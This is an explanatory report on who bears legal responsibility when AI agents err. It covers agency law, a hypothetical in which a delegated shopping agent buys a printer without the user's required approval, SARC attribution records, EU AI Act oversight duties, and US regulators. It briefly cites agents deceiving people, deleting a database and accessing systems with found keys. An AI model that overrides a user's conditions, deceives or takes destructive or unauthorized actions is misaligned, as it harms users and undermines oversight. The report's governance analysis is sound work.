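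A human agent owes the principal duties of loyalty and care, and the principal can sue for a breach. An AI agent owes no duties and has no money to pay damages. A court also can't simply treat it as an employee, because the rule that usually makes an employer liable for an employee's negligence at work requires a person who was negligent. Someone who suffers a loss because of software normally has to show that a company was careless, broke a contract or sold a defective product.

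Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law mainly to identify problems, such as an agent that knows more than its principal or has too much discretion. People usually control human agents through incentives, monitoring and the threat of legal action. Kolt argues that these methods may work poorly for AI systems that make hard-to-interpret decisions at great speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents' activities visible and to assign liability for them.

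The analogy works better for the companies involved. A company that agrees to run errands for a customer through software may itself be the customer's agent, with the usual duties. The company may disclaim that role in its terms of service, in which case contract and consumer law matter more. Treating the software as an instrument also leaves open whose instrument it is, since the customer gives the orders but the company runs the program.

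Companies are unlikely to succeed in blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. Vogel notes that California law now bars defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

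### One unauthorized purchase

Suppose Priya, who runs a small design studio, tells an AI assistant, "Find me a good printer for under $600, and show me before you buy." The assistant company's orchestrator passes the job to a second company's shopping agent with the instruction "Get the best printer under $600." The shopping agent buys one for $560 with Priya's saved card, and the retailer doesn't accept returns. Both agents run on a model from the same developer.

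Whether Priya has to pay the retailer is a separate question from who should compensate her. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal, so the lack of review alone does not void the sale. The retailer would probably argue that Priya gave the assistant apparent authority by connecting it to her account and saving her card. That argument would be weaker if the retailer's terms banned AI agents, because a business that refuses agents can hardly claim that it relied on one. Some banks have started to refuse unvetted agents.

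If Priya keeps the printer because she likes it, she has probably ratified the purchase. But the Restatement makes an exception for a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss. If she keeps the printer because she can't return it, she may be bound to the retailer and still have a claim against whoever acted as her agent.

The table shows what would affect each party's share of the responsibility.

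| Party | Points towards responsibility | Points away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | She had told the assistant that it could buy office supplies without asking | She asked to see the printer first and objected promptly |
| Assistant company | Its orchestrator dropped her condition, and it let agents pay without confirmation | It passed the condition on, and the shopping company had agreed to enforce it |
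| Shopping company | Its agent ignored the condition or skipped a check that the contract required | It followed a clear order and had no sign that approval was missing |
| Model developer | It knew that the model often dropped conditions when delegating, but advertised the opposite | It disclosed the weakness, and the companies chose not to add a payment check |

On the facts given, the assistant company is the easiest to hold responsible. It received Priya's full instruction, its orchestrator dropped the condition, and it chose the shopping company. If it counts as her agent and the shopping company as its subagent, it is also responsible to her for the shopping company's conduct. The developer is the hardest to hold responsible, because one dropped condition doesn't show that a model is defective.

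If the orchestrator had instead passed on "show her before you buy" and the shopping agent had ignored it, most of the fault would shift to the shopping company. Priya could still complain to the assistant company, which would then try to recover the money under its contract with the shopping company, though that contract may not help. When Vogel's organisation, EqualAI, had senior executives work through a simulated crisis, the mock company's vendor contracts did not specify who is responsible for an agent's errors, and its audit trails lacked the detail needed to reconstruct what an agent had done.

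### The record that attribution needs

To tell these two versions of the purchase apart, an investigator needs a record of the handoff. Besanson's *SARC* (2026), a design for enforcing rules while agents run, attaches an attribution record to every action:

α = ⟨*P*, planner, executor, tool, auth, *C*⟩.

| Field | Meaning | In the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | The chain from the original principal to the acting agent | Priya, orchestrator, shopping agent |
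| planner | The agent that chose the action | Shopping agent |
| executor | The agent that called the tool | Shopping agent |
| tool | The tool it used | Retailer's checkout |
| auth | The authority that every link in the chain had at that moment | Search for printers, but buy only with Priya's approval |
| *C* | The limits that the system checked, with the results | Price under $600: passed |

The problem is visible in the last two rows, since the purchase required Priya's approval and no check for it appears. A system that fully enforced SARC's rules should have blocked the payment. In SARC, as with delegation credentials, authority only narrows along the chain.

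Without this record, the orchestrator might keep only the shopping agent's report: "Bought the best printer for $560, within budget." This is true, but it doesn't show whether the orchestrator ordered a purchase or the shopping agent decided on one itself. Besanson argues that a summary of the form "the agent decided X" loses this distinction between a delegated decision and an autonomous one. The orchestrator may also be the source of the error. If it wrongly believes that Priya asked for a purchase, its summary is likely to repeat the mistake and report a success.

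SARC therefore attaches each worker's full record beneath the orchestrator's entry for that handoff, producing a tree instead of a single list. The tree matters more in longer chains. If the shopping agent had hired a price-comparison agent, which had hired another agent, a flat log could show which agent took each action but not how those actions related to Priya's request. Besanson calls this "attribution dilution".

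The record also has to show who was supposed to check each limit. The shopping agent can compare a price with $600, but it can't check the studio's monthly budget if it doesn't have access to the accounts. Among the agents that have the necessary information, SARC's rules assign the check to the one closest to the action, so the limit still applies when a subagent can't evaluate it. If Priya's business partner also has to approve equipment, SARC requires both approvals unless the designer explicitly states that one is enough.

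For this purchase, an investigator would also need the exact wording of the handoff, to see where "show me before you buy" was dropped. The two companies would each hold part of the evidence, and the shopping company might not want to show its agent's full record to a business partner. They would have to agree in advance on which records to share and how to protect them from later changes.

Besanson tested SARC's enforcement in 50 simulated runs of an invented procurement task. SARC allowed no violations of hard limits when its checks were perfectly accurate, but violations increased as Besanson added errors to them. The test doesn't show that SARC's records would help anyone settle a dispute. Besanson also states that SARC does not certify legal compliance, since someone still has to translate the law into the right checks.

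Companies also need to keep these records long enough. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public list of 59 agent incidents since July 2025, in which the median incident took 70 days to come to light. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the evidence in more than half of those cases.

### What the EU AI Act requires today

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them, though the Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. The Act's main duties on human oversight and monitoring do not apply as of December 2026.

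| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities | Applies since February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models, including risk management for those with systemic risk | Applies since August 2025 |
| Transparency when an AI system interacts with people or generates content | Applies since August 2026, with a later deadline of 2 December 2026 for some existing systems |
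| Human oversight, monitoring and logs for high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Many of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of those standards had appeared by October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated that month. The first new date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, and the second is for AI in regulated products.

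Once the duties apply, *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the company that provides a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to override or reverse its output and halt it safely with a stop button or similar control, according to the text Mishcon de Reya reproduces. An organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls a deployer, must assign competent people to oversee it. It must also monitor the system's operation and keep logs for at least six months, long enough to cover the median incident on Manifold's list. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary adds that deployers must report risks and incidents.

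Priya's assistant might be subject to these duties even though buying a printer is not a high-risk use, because the label depends on what the provider says the product is for. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a product that its maker presents as suitable for almost anything can count as high-risk unless the maker clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also assesses complex and agentic systems as a whole, so a company probably couldn't avoid the rules by dividing a high-risk task among several harmless-looking agents.

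A business can also take on the provider's duties if it changes an existing system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The shopping company might do this by adapting its agent to screen job applicants. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission is preparing separate ones on how responsibilities pass along the supply chain.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. It advises providers to start with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Such an inventory would be useful for any orchestrator, even one that is not high-risk.

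The Act regulates how companies build and supervise AI systems and leaves most compensation to other laws, so none of these duties determines who refunds Priya. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not normally cover an unwanted purchase.

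### The FTC, NIST and Singapore

US regulators are relying mostly on existing law. In February 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had no immediate plans for rules specific to AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Where the FTC Stands on AI* (2026). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told lawmakers in April that the agency should not become an overarching AI regulator, as Koenig reported in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (2026).

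On 25 September, Ferguson objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and compared an agent to any other tool that does what someone tells it to do. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he also said that when companies had blamed a system for slipping out of control, audit trails later showed it following instructions.

That factual claim is too broad, since nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone or the PocketOS agent to delete a database. But Ferguson's legal point doesn't depend on that claim, because a company can be responsible for giving an agent too much access even if nobody ordered what the agent did with it.

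Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a de facto federal standard for detailed logs. Cautious companies may treat it as one, but Brinsa is right that Ferguson's remarks are not law. No rule, statute or court decision yet supports them. The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation organisation METR that covers safety controls on agents. The investigation may show how far the FTC's existing powers reach.

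The FTC could most easily use those powers against a company that made a false promise. As a commissioner in 2024, Ferguson opposed a case against the writing service Rytr because he thought a company should not be liable merely because others could misuse its product. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for misleading customers about what its AI could do. If Priya's assistant company had advertised that its assistant always asks before buying, the FTC would have a much better case than if the company had promised nothing.

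The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with autonomous agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, so if an agent enters another company's system with a key it happens to find, prosecutors may find nobody who intended it. Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending the law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage.

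The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The same month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what they are authorized to do. Singapore had already gone further in January with its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises organisations to limit an agent's risks before using it, keep people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. It also recommends allocating responsibilities clearly within an organisation and with its outside suppliers. The framework is voluntary, and NIST's work so far creates no legal duties for companies either.

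### Deployers, developers or users?

In the wider debate, "deployer" usually means the company that puts an agent into service and connects it to tools and accounts. The Act defines the term differently, and would probably make Priya's studio the deployer and the assistant company a provider. Brinsa makes a similar complaint about "developer", since several companies in a chain may each develop part of the system. Asking what each party could control is therefore more useful than asking what it is called.

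The case for holding deployers responsible is that they decide what an agent can do in practice. They issue its credentials, set spending limits and choose which actions need confirmation. The assistant company could have prevented Priya's loss by requiring confirmation before payment, even if the model misunderstood her. It also serves many customers, so it can spread the cost of occasional mistakes through its prices. But a deployer can't inspect how a developer trained the model, and its own tests may miss rare failures.

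A developer can fix a flaw in its model for every company that uses it. If a model tends to drop conditions when it delegates, thousands of companies may be affected, and none of them can retrain a closed model. Making developers pay for the harm would give them a reason to reward restraint in training as well as finished tasks. But the developer doesn't know what Priya said or why the assistant company skipped the payment check. If it were liable for every misuse of a general-purpose model, it might restrict useful products or leave the market to companies that can afford the risk.

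One argument for holding users responsible is that they choose the task, receive most of the benefit, and are the only ones who know what they want. If they never faced consequences for vague instructions, they would have less reason to be clear. This argument is strongest for professionals. A lawyer who sends a client an agent's work without reading it can't reasonably put all the blame on the software. The argument is weak for Priya, who stated her condition plainly and couldn't see the handoff where it was lost.

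For consumer services and small businesses like Priya's, responsibility should probably start with the company that offers the service and controls its permissions. It could refund her first and then recover a share from the shopping company or the developer if the record shows that either was at fault. She would not have to work out which of three companies dropped her instruction, and hiring a lawyer to do it would hardly be worthwhile for $560.
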